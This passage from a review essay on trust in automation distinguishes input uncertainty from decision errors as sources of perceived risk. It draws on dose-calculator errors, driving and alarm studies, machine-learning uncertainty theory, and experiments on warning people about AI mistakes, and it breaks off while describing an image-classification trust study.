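# Uncertain inputs and decision errors as sources of perceived risk in automated systems

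## Trust, perceived risk and how they are measured

A hospital dose calculator takes a patient's body weight, applies a rule and shows a nurse how much of a drug to give. Suppose a child weighs 18 kilograms and someone types 81. The dose will be dangerous even if the rule is correct. The calculator can also show the wrong dose when the weight is correct but the rule is faulty. Input uncertainty is doubt about whether the information a system receives about a case is accurate and complete. A decision error is a wrong output that the system produces despite accurate and sufficient input.

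The nurse usually sees only the number on the screen. She can give the dose, look up the weight again or do the sum by hand, and her choice depends partly on how much she trusts the calculator and how much harm she expects if it is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined such choices for decades, mostly with aircraft, cars, alarms and route planners. They do not seem to have a standard experiment that varies the two sources of error separately and records the perceived risk of each. The evidence comes from studies with other aims, so what each one measured and changed matters a good deal.

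### Trust is an attitude, reliance is what people do

Much of the field takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The most cited definition at the time, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), treated trust as an intention, namely a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Other writers equated trust with the vulnerable position a person ends up in.

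Lee and See settled the matter with a scheme from social psychology, due to Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour when circumstances allow. Trust belongs at the attitude step. Reliance, meaning what a person does with the system, comes at the end. (Some authors call reliance "trust behaviour", which invites confusion.)

People's use of automation doesn't always reflect their trust in it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. A nurse may doubt a dose calculator but accept its dose because six patients are waiting. An experimenter who measured trust by acceptance would wrongly record that she trusted the calculator.

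Trust can also be too high or too low. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned. Their example of distrust is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

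A person's trust may match a system's reliability on average and still be wrong for a particular patient. If a calculator is right 99 times in 100, a nurse who trusts it highly is well calibrated overall but trusts it too much for the one child whose weight a relative guessed at admission. Lee and See call part of what she would need functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between the functions of a system. A nurse with functionally specific trust could have full confidence in the arithmetic and very little in the weight field, a difference that a single trust score for the whole calculator would not show.

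### Why someone has to have something to lose

In engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *How Can I Trust You* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a driving-simulator study, takes this definition from the standard ISO 12100. The usual shorthand is probability multiplied by severity. Perceived risk is a person's own estimate of those two quantities, right or wrong. Stakes refer only to severity, meaning how bad a wrong decision would be, whatever caused it.

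Some definitions of risk include the probability of failure but not its severity. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* proposes to measure the risk of using automation as the number of failed tasks divided by the number of all tasks while the automation is on. By this measure, a calculator that gets one dose in a hundred wrong carries the same risk for a vitamin as for morphine, which is hard to reconcile with how people on a hospital ward would use the word.

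Vulnerability is an important part of Lee and See's definition of trust. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker reviewed the foundational theories of trust and concluded that people need trust only where risk exists or where they perceive it. If a wrong answer can do no harm, it matters little whether the nurse trusts the calculator.

In laboratory studies, participants' reliance on an automated aid may not reflect their trust in it if they lose nothing when it errs. A student who thinks poorly of the aid may still accept all its advice because checking takes effort, so the data show low trust together with high reliance. When an error would hurt the student, the same low trust should lead to checking.

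### Questionnaires, single questions and behaviour

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues developed more than twenty years ago. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements express confidence ("The system is dependable") and five express suspicion ("I am wary of the system"). Researchers reverse the scores for the five suspicion statements, then average all twelve scores.

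The scale had little formal validation for most of that time. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) provided some in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In their first study, 270 people each read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app. The system performed well in half of the stories and badly in the other half. Average trust was higher after good performance than after bad: 4.55 versus 2.95 for the car, 5.03 versus 3.38 for the assistant, and 4.66 versus 2.66 for the medical app. Higher trust scores also went with stronger stated intentions to follow the system's recommendation. A statistical model that included these scores accounted for more than 70% of the variation in those intentions for every application. However, participants only stated their intentions and did not have to act on a recommendation.

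So the scale reflects whether a system has done well, but the stories were not designed to test whether it also reflects why a system did badly. In the bad version of the virtual-assistant story, the assistant recommends a phone plan that turns out to have poor reception in the user's area and too little data. The assistant may have had no information about reception there, or it may have had the information and ranked the plans badly. Readers of the story cannot tell which, and the trust score drops either way.

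One of the trust scale's twelve statements, "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome", is close to a question about perceived risk. McGrath and colleagues found that responses to it rise and fall with responses to the items on deception and suspicion. Because this item overlaps with perceived risk, a study that uses the scale will find a slightly stronger link between low trust and high perceived risk than it otherwise would. One item in twelve will not produce a large correlation by itself.

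The other feature is the word "system". In *Humans vs. Robots*, an experiment on pointing gestures, some people in the pilot test took "the system" to mean the stage on which the pointing happened, so the researchers replaced the word with "arm". The same confusion could arise with a dose calculator, because "the system" might include the scale that weighed the child and the record that stored the weight. A nurse who blames a bad dose on the scale might rate the calculator high or low, depending on whether she counts the scale as part of the system, and the researcher could not tell from her rating whether she did.

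Other questionnaires divide trust more finely. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a narrative review, describes Körber's 19-item scale, whose five parts cover reliability and competence, familiarity, trust, understanding, and the intentions of the developers. Researchers can analyse each part separately. With Schaefer's scale for robots, people instead estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet given criteria. None of Körber's five parts deals with the quality of the information that reaches the system, so the scale does not measure input uncertainty separately.

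Answering twelve or nineteen questions takes time and interrupts whatever the person was doing, so McGrath and colleagues produced a three-item version of the Jian scale. Many researchers use just one question. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers over an intercom "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" eight times in each drive of about fifteen minutes, with answers from 1 to 7. A long questionnaire could not measure trust that often. However, McGrath and colleagues note, citing an earlier review, that results are hard to compare between studies when researchers write their own single questions.

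Measures of perceived risk are less settled than measures of trust. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, in *In Automation We Trust* (2016), used one five-point question. *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios*, a brain-imaging study, used two seven-point questions on whether drivers felt any sensation of risk or threat, one about the whole scenario and one about the accident at the end. The researchers wrote the questions themselves because they knew of no validated self-report measure of risk perception for driving. Neither question covers the cause of the danger, so a driver who thought the car had failed to detect an obstacle could give the same rating as one who thought it had detected the obstacle but made a bad decision.

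Some researchers measure perceived risk during a trial instead of waiting until the end. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (2022), participants continuously rated perceived risk while the automated car reacted to merging and braking vehicles, and these ratings agreed with what they reported afterwards. Participants' use of the brakes was a good indicator of high perceived risk and low trust. Physiological measures were less consistent indicators. Pupil size was related to perceived risk only in the most critical events, and heart rate rose during events but was unrelated to how critical they were.

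Most people who deploy automated systems care mainly about behaviour. Behavioural measures include braking, how often people accept a recommendation, check it first or take over, and how much they watch the system. All of these can change for reasons other than trust, such as a hospital requiring a second check. But behaviour can also show whether people are checking the input or the decision, and researchers could make more use of this. For example, a nurse may check the input by reopening the patient's record to confirm the weight used to calculate a dose, or check the decision by working out the dose on paper. An experiment that offers both checks and counts them separately can measure this difference, which a trust score combines into one number.

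### Situational and relational risk

An established distinction divides perceived risk into situational and relational risk. Perceived situational risk is the danger a person sees in the circumstances, such as a busy road, a storm or a fragile patient. Perceived relational risk is the danger they see in depending on a particular system. One can be high while the other is low. For example, a cautious driver may see little danger in an empty motorway but a lot in letting an unfamiliar autopilot drive on it.

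Li and colleagues (2019), in *No Risk No Trust*, studied trust and perceived risk in highly automated driving. They first designed nine driving scenarios and found that participants distinguished levels of risk by the type of traffic and by abnormal vehicle behaviour. In a second experiment, they varied the riskiness of the situation and the introductory information about the automation's reliability. People reported the most trust and the least relational risk when the information described a highly reliable system and when the driving situation was low-risk.

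In their review, Stuck and colleagues report that perceived situational risk affects behaviour towards the automation, while perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. They describe the research behind these findings as limited, and the measures are also new. Stuck developed and validated scales for both kinds of risk in her 2020 doctoral thesis, but the brain-imaging study still did not use an existing scale for the two, on the ground that it needed validation.

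A bad input can create either situational or relational risk, so this division does not match the one between bad inputs and bad decisions. In the earlier example of the child's weight, if the child arrives unconscious after an accident and nobody can weigh her, the missing weight is part of the emergency, and a nurse would naturally count it as situational risk. If the calculator tends to pull old weights from the wrong field in the record, the input is just as bad, but the danger comes from depending on this calculator, so the risk is relational. A faulty dosing rule is also a relational risk. A nurse who reports high relational risk may therefore be worried about the data, the rule, or both.

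Heavy rain makes the road slippery, which is a danger for any driver, human or not. It can also degrade what an automated car's sensors pick up, which is an input problem. A single rating of situational risk would combine the two.

### Experiments that raise the stakes

A "high-risk" condition in this literature usually gives errors more serious consequences or makes the surroundings more dangerous, but does not change the source of the errors. The studies differ mainly in how researchers persuade participants that there is something to lose.

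The easiest way to vary perceived risk in a study is to describe the risk in a cover story. Perkins and colleagues (2010) had people plan routes with an aid that recommended a decision, and told some of them about driving hazards along the way. People relied on the aid less when the described risk was high. Lyons and Stokes (2012) used a military navigation task in which the chance of an attack varied. Participants had a human adviser and an automated tool that supplied information (a map of past attacks). In this study, high risk shifted reliance towards the tool.

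In the second result, people may have turned away from the human adviser because his advice was bad, in which case the finding has little to do with automation. He proposed a route without giving any reasoning, and in the high-risk condition his advice always contradicted the record of earlier attacks. This gives good reason to doubt some readers' interpretation that people rely on machines in dangerous situations. Pearson and colleagues raise a related concern about how consistent the adviser was from trial to trial, and add that the study had only 40 participants and did not measure trust.

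Pearson and colleagues ran their own version with 126 students, who had to choose the safest route for a convoy after a map and a human intelligence officer recommended different ones. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more. Perceived risk did not predict trust in the map, but heavier workload predicted lower trust in it. The experimenters did not manipulate perceived risk and measured it only after the choice, so the direction of influence is unclear. Students who had just backed the officer against the map might well have decided afterward that the situation was dangerous. The task did not mark either recommendation as wrong or provide a way to separate bad intelligence from bad reasoning about it.

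One weakness of cover stories is that participants know the convoy is imaginary, whereas a time penalty is real, though small. Sato and colleagues (2020) told one group, but not the other, that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. Participants worked with information automation, which gathers or analyses information and leaves the decision to the person. The threatened group perceived substantially more risk, but the threat had no overall effect on task performance, attention or trust. The threatened group reported slightly higher trust only under high workload.

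These studies differ too much to show that stories influence people but time penalties do not. Perkins and colleagues and Lyons and Stokes recorded what people did, whereas the trust result from Sato and colleagues concerns what people felt, and the tasks and aids also differed. Other researchers pay people according to their performance, and some use virtual reality, where a mistake can end in a simulated fall from a height.

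Ebinger and colleagues combined several ways of raising risk. Their 40 participants drove a low-risk route in sunshine with a highly reliable automated car. The high-risk drive had heavy rain, poor visibility, four slight swerves towards the lane marking, and a warning that half of the promised payment depended on driving performance (everyone received the full amount). Under high risk, drivers trusted the car less, took over more often and watched the road more. This is convincing evidence that people respond to danger, but it is close to useless for identifying the source of danger, because any one of three changes could explain the drop in trust: the payment changed the stakes, the rain cast doubt on what the car could sense, and the swerves looked like bad driving.

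*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) provides the best reason to care about stakes. Eighty-eight people flew a simulated aircraft while a second system gave them warning signals. The signals were correct 90% or 60% of the time. The errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. The researchers told half of the participants that poor performance would extend the session without extra pay.

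The experimenters recorded two kinds of behaviour: compliance, which is responding when the system signals, and reliance, which they defined more narrowly than usual as carrying on with the main task when the system gives no signal. False alarms reduced compliance, and misses reduced reliance. The experimenters then tested for mediation, in this case whether false alarms reduced compliance by lowering trust. They found this path in the group with something to lose but not in the low-risk group. Misses are also errors, but the experimenters found no sign that they changed behaviour through trust.

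In his doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), Chancey argues that trust can mediate the effect of alarm errors on dependence only if the operator has a clear choice about whether to depend on the system and recognises a risk in the outcome. This fits the student who has nothing to lose, and whose opinion of the aid does not affect whether they accept its advice.

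This result comes from 88 people split by both risk and type of error, which left only about 22 in each combination, few for an analysis of this kind. Two earlier experiments that did not manipulate risk, Bustamante (2009) and Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), also found that the automation's errors changed behaviour, but not through trust. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) gives weaker support than it appears to, however, because its participants were paid according to performance and so did have a little to lose.

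The errors in Chancey's experiment varied in direction (false alarm or miss) and frequency, but not in cause. A false alarm can come from a noisy sensor, which is an input problem, or from a badly chosen threshold applied to a clean signal, which is a decision error. A pilot who hears the alarm cannot tell which of the two caused it.

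## Two sources of a wrong decision and how their risks add up

Hospital records sometimes show where a wrong dose came from. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a 17-month-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department with an infection around one eye. She weighed 25 pounds (11.3 kilograms), but the triage nurse entered her weight as 25 kilograms. The doctors used that weight to prescribe 225 milligrams of the antibiotic clindamycin three times a day, when each dose should have been 113 milligrams. The girl had taken four doses before her mother, a medical student, noticed the wrong weight on the discharge papers and phoned the hospital. Apart from mild diarrhoea, the girl came to no harm.

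### From the scale to the dose

A dose like this one involves four steps. Someone weighs the child, someone enters the weight, software computes the dose, and the dose is shown to a prescriber. Here the weighing and the computation were correct, but the entry was wrong. Such software multiplies the recommended daily dose per kilogram by the weight, divides by the number of doses a day, and rounds to an amount a parent can measure out.

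Bad input can arise during measurement as well as entry. Bokser mentions parents who recall a weight from the child's last visit, and patients with only one foot on the scale. Decision errors arise during computation or output. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch's *Weight-based Medication Errors in Children* (2022) describes a computation mistake that led to a child receiving a tenfold overdose of an anticoagulant over three days.

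A wrong weight is hard to catch later. Bokser points out that the pharmacy would probably have received the same 25 kilograms from the hospital's system, so a pharmacist who redid the calculation would have got the same excessive dose. To catch the error, someone had to look at the child, or at least compare the weight with her age.

In *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015) used almost the same division to assess 46 apps for people with diabetes. Their "input issues" were flaws that make a wrong value more likely to enter the calculation, such as accepting negative numbers. Their "output issues" could produce a wrong dose even when the user entered everything correctly. In 17 apps, for example, the dose on the screen did not reliably update when the user changed the numbers. Users can guard against input issues by double-checking their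 entries, but only the developer can fix output issues. They found input issues in 44 apps and output issues in 31. These figures count flawed apps, so they don't show how often either kind of flaw leads to a wrong dose.

### Adding the two risks

Let q be the chance that the input for a case is bad, e the error rate on good input, and r the error rate on bad input. Then

P(wrong) = (1 − q)e + qr

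The term (1 − q)e is the share of all cases in which the system errs on good input. These cases are the decision errors. The term qr is the share of all cases in which it errs on bad input. No case belongs to both groups, so the shares add.

Bokser writes that an incorrect weight will always produce a dosing error, which means r = 1. That is fair when pounds are entered as kilograms, but r is usually lower. For example, a child recorded at 11.4 kilograms instead of 11.3 will get practically the same dose after rounding.

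It also depends on what the software does with bad input. Huckvale and colleagues found apps that broke basic clinical assumptions, such as by treating a blank glucose field as a reading of zero. The usual correction dose is the current glucose reading minus the target, divided by how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose. With a target of 6 and a drop of 2 per unit, a blank field gives a correction of minus three units, whatever the person's real glucose. An app that calculated no dose when the field was blank would not give a wrong one. Huckvale and colleagues class this flaw as an output issue, but in the formula it falls under qr because the input was incomplete.

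Real values for these quantities are scarce. *Weighty Matters*, a comparison of two ways to estimate the weight of children treated before they reach hospital, cites an estimate that about 20% of such weight estimates are inaccurate, which would make q about 0.20. Bokser cites an analysis of 479 reports of errors in obtaining or recording a patient's weight, 322 of which (67%) reached the patient. That percentage can't be taken as r because it covers only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

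Multiplying P(wrong) by the stakes, S, gives the expected loss. Machine learning defines risk in much the same way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define it as the expected loss over all the cases a model may be given. Using a single S assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm. If they don't, each term needs its own S. For example, entering pounds as kilograms more than doubles the weight, while a faulty rounding rule may change the result by a few milligrams.

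### Two calculators that are wrong equally often

Suppose a hospital can choose between two dose calculators. Calculator A usually receives accurate patient weights (q = 0.02) but has a poor rule (e = 0.10, r = 0.60). Calculator B has a good rule (e = 0.0125, r = 0.50) but often receives inaccurate weights (q = 0.20). Both give the wrong dose in 11% of cases.

| Per 1,000 cases | Calculator A | Calculator B |
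|---|---|---|
| Cases with bad input | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong doses on bad input | 12 | 100 |
| Cases with good input | 980 | 800 |
| Wrong doses on good input | 98 | 10 |
| All wrong doses | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong doses left if a person corrects every case with bad input | 98 | 10 |

If a warning flags every bad input and a person corrects the dose in every flagged case, calculator A still errs in 9.8% of all cases and calculator B in only 1%. If the person instead corrects only the weight and reruns the calculator, the error rates are slightly higher, at 10% and 1.25%, because the rule can also fail on the corrected weight.

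A nurse should therefore rely on the two calculators differently, although they are equally reliable. With B, she can reasonably accept an unflagged dose, since only one in 80 of those is wrong, and spend her time on the flagged cases. With A, one unflagged dose in ten is wrong, so she has to keep redoing the sum, and the warning saves her little work. A single trust score that matched the 11% error rate would be well calibrated for both calculators, but she could not use it to tell them apart.

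Without a warning, every dose looks equally doubtful, but knowing which calculator the ward uses still helps. Suppose the nurse has time for one check per patient. Weighing every child again and rerunning the calculator would cut B's wrong doses from 110 to about 13 per thousand, but A's only to 100. Redoing the sum with the recorded weight would remove A's 98 errors on good input, but only 10 of B's. If she has no time for either check and must accept the dose, the difference between the calculators doesn't matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar point about learning algorithms, that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when a decision is forced, but not when one can refuse, delay or gather more information.

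Assuming a perfect warning is generous. If the warning caught only half of the bad weights, B would still err in 6% of cases. Bokser proposes software that compares each new weight with the child's previous weight or with a growth chart. It would have easily caught the weight of 25 kilograms, because the 98th percentile for a girl of 17 months is 12.9 kilograms. It would miss a wrong but plausible weight. Many real apps do far less. Only 11 of the 46 insulin apps flagged extreme glucose values, and only one blocked the calculation.

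Perceived risk has the same form, with the person's own estimates in place of the true values:

perceived risk = [(1 − q′)e′ + q′r′] × S′

A nurse who never doubts the recorded weight has set q′ to zero. If her other estimates are right, she expects calculator A to err in 10% of cases, which is close to the truth, but she expects only 1.25% from B, underestimating its error rate almost ninefold. A nurse who thinks computers never miscalculate makes the opposite mistake of setting e′ to zero, and expects errors in 1.2% of cases from A and 10% from B. Bokser suspects that the clinicians in the emergency department trusted the calculation and probably didn't review the weight, which is the first nurse's mistake. Hardly anyone multiplies such numbers in their head, and people may not combine their estimates this way at all, but the formula gives a benchmark for the risk they report.

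### Cases that are hard to classify

Software can fail on input that a person would find easy to interpret. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce an example in which changing "this" to "that" in a scathing film review changes a program's classification from negative to positive. Both versions contain everything a reader needs to classify the review correctly, so the mistake is a decision error, just like misreading a sharp photograph.

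Whether a mistake counts as a decision error or bad input depends on where the system's boundary is. If an image classifier labels a person "stone wall" and passes the label to a program that steers a robot, the mistake is a decision error by the classifier and bad input for the steering program. An experimenter therefore has to specify which of them counts as "the system".

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) uses three categories instead of two: the limits of the model, poor data quality, such as a dark or blurred image, and use outside the model's intended scope. Its example of the last is a model tested on German traffic signs and then used on American roads. The image of an American sign may be flawless. If so, misreading it is a decision error, even if the model works well in Germany.

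A warning can cover both blurred images and foreign signs. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a "wrapper" around the model that combines estimates of both problems for the current input. Kläs explains that this may need a separate component because training tends to discard information that doesn't help identify the object in an image, such as its low resolution, even though a warning would need that information.

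A model that learned from poor training data can fail on a new case even when the input is good. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) lists uncertainty in the training data separately from uncertainty in new input, as do Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) in *Show or Suppress?*. The distinction also makes sense for the user, because weighing the child again will not repair a rule damaged by bad training data. The resulting mistakes are therefore decision errors.

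More of the same data will not correct the rule either. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, show that a model trained on error-prone yes-or-no labels learns the true probability of a yes, plus the probability of a false yes, minus the probability of a false no. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the people labelling the records mislabel 5% of the patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. The labels then contain 4.5% false positives and 0.5% false negatives, so the model learns a rate of 14%. It overestimates the disease rate by two-fifths, even though the labellers were equally likely to mislabel a sick patient and a healthy one.

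Insulin from an earlier injection keeps working for hours, so taking a second full dose during that time can be dangerous. 35 of the 46 insulin apps relied on users to know that they should allow for this. Even if a user entered every number correctly and the app applied its formula correctly, the dose could still be too high because the calculation left out the insulin still working.

This is input uncertainty by definition, because the information was accurate but insufficient. A check for blank fields would not detect the problem, since no field is empty, and the user can't supply the missing fact because the app has no place for it. An ambiguous request to a language model is easier to fix because the program can ask for clarification. A reader could reasonably blame the developer, but the developer's mistake was leaving out an input, so a better formula for the existing inputs would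 not fix it.

*Bad luck.* A child may react badly to a dose that was right given everything anyone could have known. Neither the input nor the decision was at fault. If such cases count as errors, e cannot fall below a certain minimum. For example, if 30 of every 100 patients who look identical on paper respond badly to a drug, software that must predict yes or no will be wrong for at least 30 of them. It could avoid the error by reporting a 30% chance. An experimenter who scores a system by outcomes alone will count such cases as decision errors. Experimenters should instead compare the system's choices with the best ones that the available information allowed.

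However, it is hard to say what "anyone could have known." In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) contrast a die roll, which someone could in principle predict from enough physical detail, with radioactive decay, which standard quantum mechanics treats as random however much anyone measures. Medicine mostly resembles the die roll, so an outcome that seems like bad luck today may become predictable once someone finds a blood test for the missing variable.

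### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning uses a different distinction, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and is usually held to be impossible to remove with further information. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so further information can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples are a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

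Gruber and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which aleatoric uncertainty is Var(Y|x), the spread of the outcome Y among cases with the same input x, and epistemic uncertainty is everything else. Under this definition, noisy input cannot be equated with aleatoric uncertainty, or decision errors with epistemic uncertainty.

Take noisy input first. Let x be the recorded weight and Z the true one. If the recording adds nothing once the true weight is known, Gruber and colleagues' result is

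Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|Z) | x] + Var[E(Y|Z) | x]

The first term is the spread that would remain if the true weight were known, and the second is the extra spread from not knowing it. Suppose a record shows 11 kilograms, the true weight is equally likely to be 10 or 12, and the right dose is exactly 10 milligrams per kilogram. The right dose is then 100 or 120 milligrams, with a standard deviation of 10. The true weight would determine the dose exactly, so the first term is zero and all of the uncertainty comes from the bad recording. This uncertainty is aleatoric for software that receives only the record, but a nurse with a working scale could remove it in a minute.

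Missing variables have a similar effect. Hüllermeier and Waegeman plot two groups of cases that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. The overlap is aleatoric uncertainty when only the first feature is recorded, and adding the second removes it. They add that more features generally make a model harder to fit, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

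Decision errors don't fit neatly under epistemic uncertainty either. A calculator with a wrong constant in its code will give the same wrong dose every time, and its users may feel no uncertainty. An error is an event, whereas uncertainty is a state that exists before the answer is known. Even when a model's limits do cause uncertainty, researchers disagree about how to classify it. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes the dispute over a model too simple for its task. Some researchers call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it within that type of model. Others object that a better type of model would remove it.

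*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that the problem is using the same pair of terms to describe both where uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can reduce it. For example, disagreement among the people who label data looks like irreducible noise, but clearer instructions can reduce it. This seems right, so "input uncertainty" and "decision error" are more useful terms for a nurse deciding what to check, because they describe only the source.

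Calling uncertainty "reducible" also requires specifying which information would reduce it. Young (2026) proves this with a simple example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training data come from one group, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In another group, the outcome is fixed by a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. One record from the second group is enough to learn the bit, but even a million records from the first provide no information about it. Under the standard measure, this uncertainty is entirely epistemic, although no amount of further training data from the same source can reduce it.

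This example is extreme, because even a small share of training data from the second group would eventually reduce the uncertainty. If that share were one in a thousand, though, it would take on the order of a thousand records to make much difference. A hospital that trained a dosing model almost entirely on adults could have roughly the same problem with infants.

Young's result also matters for warnings. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks separately and measure how much their predictions differ. He proves that under some forms of training this difference falls to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. If a warning relied on this difference, the nurse would then see the infants' doses with no flag.

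## Experiments in which the system makes wrong decisions

To study decision errors on their own, an experimenter has to give a system good input and make it fail anyway. Participants also have to be able to see that the input was good, because otherwise doubts about the input could also lower their trust. Researchers usually script the wrong outputs, so the errors are easy to produce, but experiments differ a lot in what participants can see.

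### Errors on input that anyone can check

The clearest example is a task that Vicente and Matute (2026) used in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants played clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue into positive and negative for an invented disease. Each picture showed a mix of dark and light cells, and the correct label depended on which colour there was more of. A simulated AI put its recommendation above each picture. In the first experiment, it mislabelled all ten pictures with 40% dark cells and none of the other fifty, an error rate of 16.7%. These were decision errors in the strict sense, because participants could see the whole input and had practised the rule.

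In the third experiment, the AI failed on the pictures with 60% dark cells. Participants who worked without it misclassified only 4% of those pictures, while participants who had it misclassified about a third. Yet more than 80% of the participants who had the AI said they had noticed errors, and their average estimate of its error rate was about 20%, close to the actual rate.

Participants' view of the AI was therefore fairly well calibrated overall, but this helped them little on the pictures the AI got wrong. The AI was always wrong on one mix of cells and never wrong on the others, so its overall error rate of 16.7% did not apply to any one kind of picture. Participants lacked the functional specificity that Lee and See describe.

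Chancey and Handley varied the overall error rate, which is the simplest thing to vary in an experiment on decision errors, but people can't tell from it where or why the system fails. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's error rate fixed and varied what people heard about it.

### Warnings that the system may be wrong

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. While the AI was on, the first group misclassified 13% of the pictures that the AI got wrong, the second 20% and the third 29%. The information made no visible difference on the pictures that the AI got right, so it did not simply make people more likely to reject the AI's recommendations.

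Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. Their data support this only weakly, because the two wordings did not differ reliably from each other. The only reliable difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group that read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. In earlier studies that Vicente and Matute cite, Kim and Song found that people who saw any performance figure trusted an AI less and accepted less of its advice than people who saw none, whether the figure gave the AI's accuracy or its error rate.

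The second experiment replaced the figure with a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. Among 198 online participants, those who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the critical pictures while the AI was on, while those who did not read it misclassified about 30%. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the same warning made no real difference (32% with it and 35% without). Because the warning clearly reduced errors in one experiment but not in the other, on nearly the same task, it would be unwise to rely on such a warning.

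The warning may help more once the AI is gone. Vicente and Matute switched the AI off for the last 25 pictures, and many participants kept making its mistake. In the third experiment, the error rates on the critical pictures were then 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for people who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never had the AI, which Vicente and Matute take as evidence that the warning protected participants. But this evidence is indirect, because the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

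The warning also seems to have changed people's behavior more than their beliefs about the AI. In the second experiment, the warned group followed the AI much less than the unwarned group. Yet among participants who had noticed errors, the warned ones estimated an error rate of 24.4% and the unwarned ones 20.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps the warning prompted people to look at the picture again without making them think the AI was much worse. However, perceived risk depends on how bad an error would be as well as how likely it is. None of the three experiments asked how bad a wrong diagnosis would be, and participants had little reason to care because the patients were imaginary.

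A general warning does not indicate whether the fault is in the input or the decision. That hardly mattered here, because a second look at the picture settled the question. But on a hospital ward, a nurse told only that "the calculator may be wrong" would not know whether to weigh the child again or redo the calculation.

### False alarms and misses

In Chancey and Handley's experiment, false alarms and misses affected different behaviours. They might also have different effects in a medical task, where telling a healthy patient that she is ill usually does less harm than sending a sick one home.

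Vicente and Matute found a hint of this by accident. In their first experiment, the AI's systematic mistake was a false positive or a false negative, depending on which instructions participants received. Participants followed the mistake more often when it was a false positive. This could have been because false positives seemed safer, or because of how the pictures looked. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore made the AI err on a different mix of cells, so that the instructions that had made its mistake a false positive now made it a false negative, and vice versa.

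Unwarned participants again followed false positives more often (35% of cases) than false negatives (24%), but the effect of error type was not statistically significant in that experiment (p = 0.27) or in the third (p = 0.06). A small effect is plausible because the results are in the same direction, but it would be much smaller than the effect of having the AI at all. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants, who were not doctors, may not have seen one type of error as worse than the other.

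The tasks also differ in what people could check. In an alarm task, silence means the system has detected no problem, but people can't constantly check whether it is right, so they learn to distrust silence after a miss. The tissue AI always showed a label next to the evidence, and participants only had to agree or disagree with it. This leaves less room for the two types of error to affect different behaviours.

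Some experiments combine false alarms and misses. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) had people drive a simulated car that sometimes asked them to take over. One drive had four correct requests, and the other had two correct requests, one false alarm and one miss. Comparing the drives can show the combined effect of the two errors but not the effect of each. All participants had heard beforehand that both errors could happen, so there was no unwarned group.

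The drivers could see the road, so they could tell that a request to take over on an empty street was wrong. But the researchers put half of them in a high-risk condition that combined videos of malfunctioning cars with fog, which makes the input uncertain, as rain did in the study by Ebinger and colleagues.

### One mistake in fourteen

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) held the number of errors constant and varied their severity and timing. The 364 participants imagined being military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting teenagers on social media. Each saw 14 images with labels from a partly simulated classifier. After saying whether they agreed with a label, they learned the correct one, so they could see both the input and the mistake.

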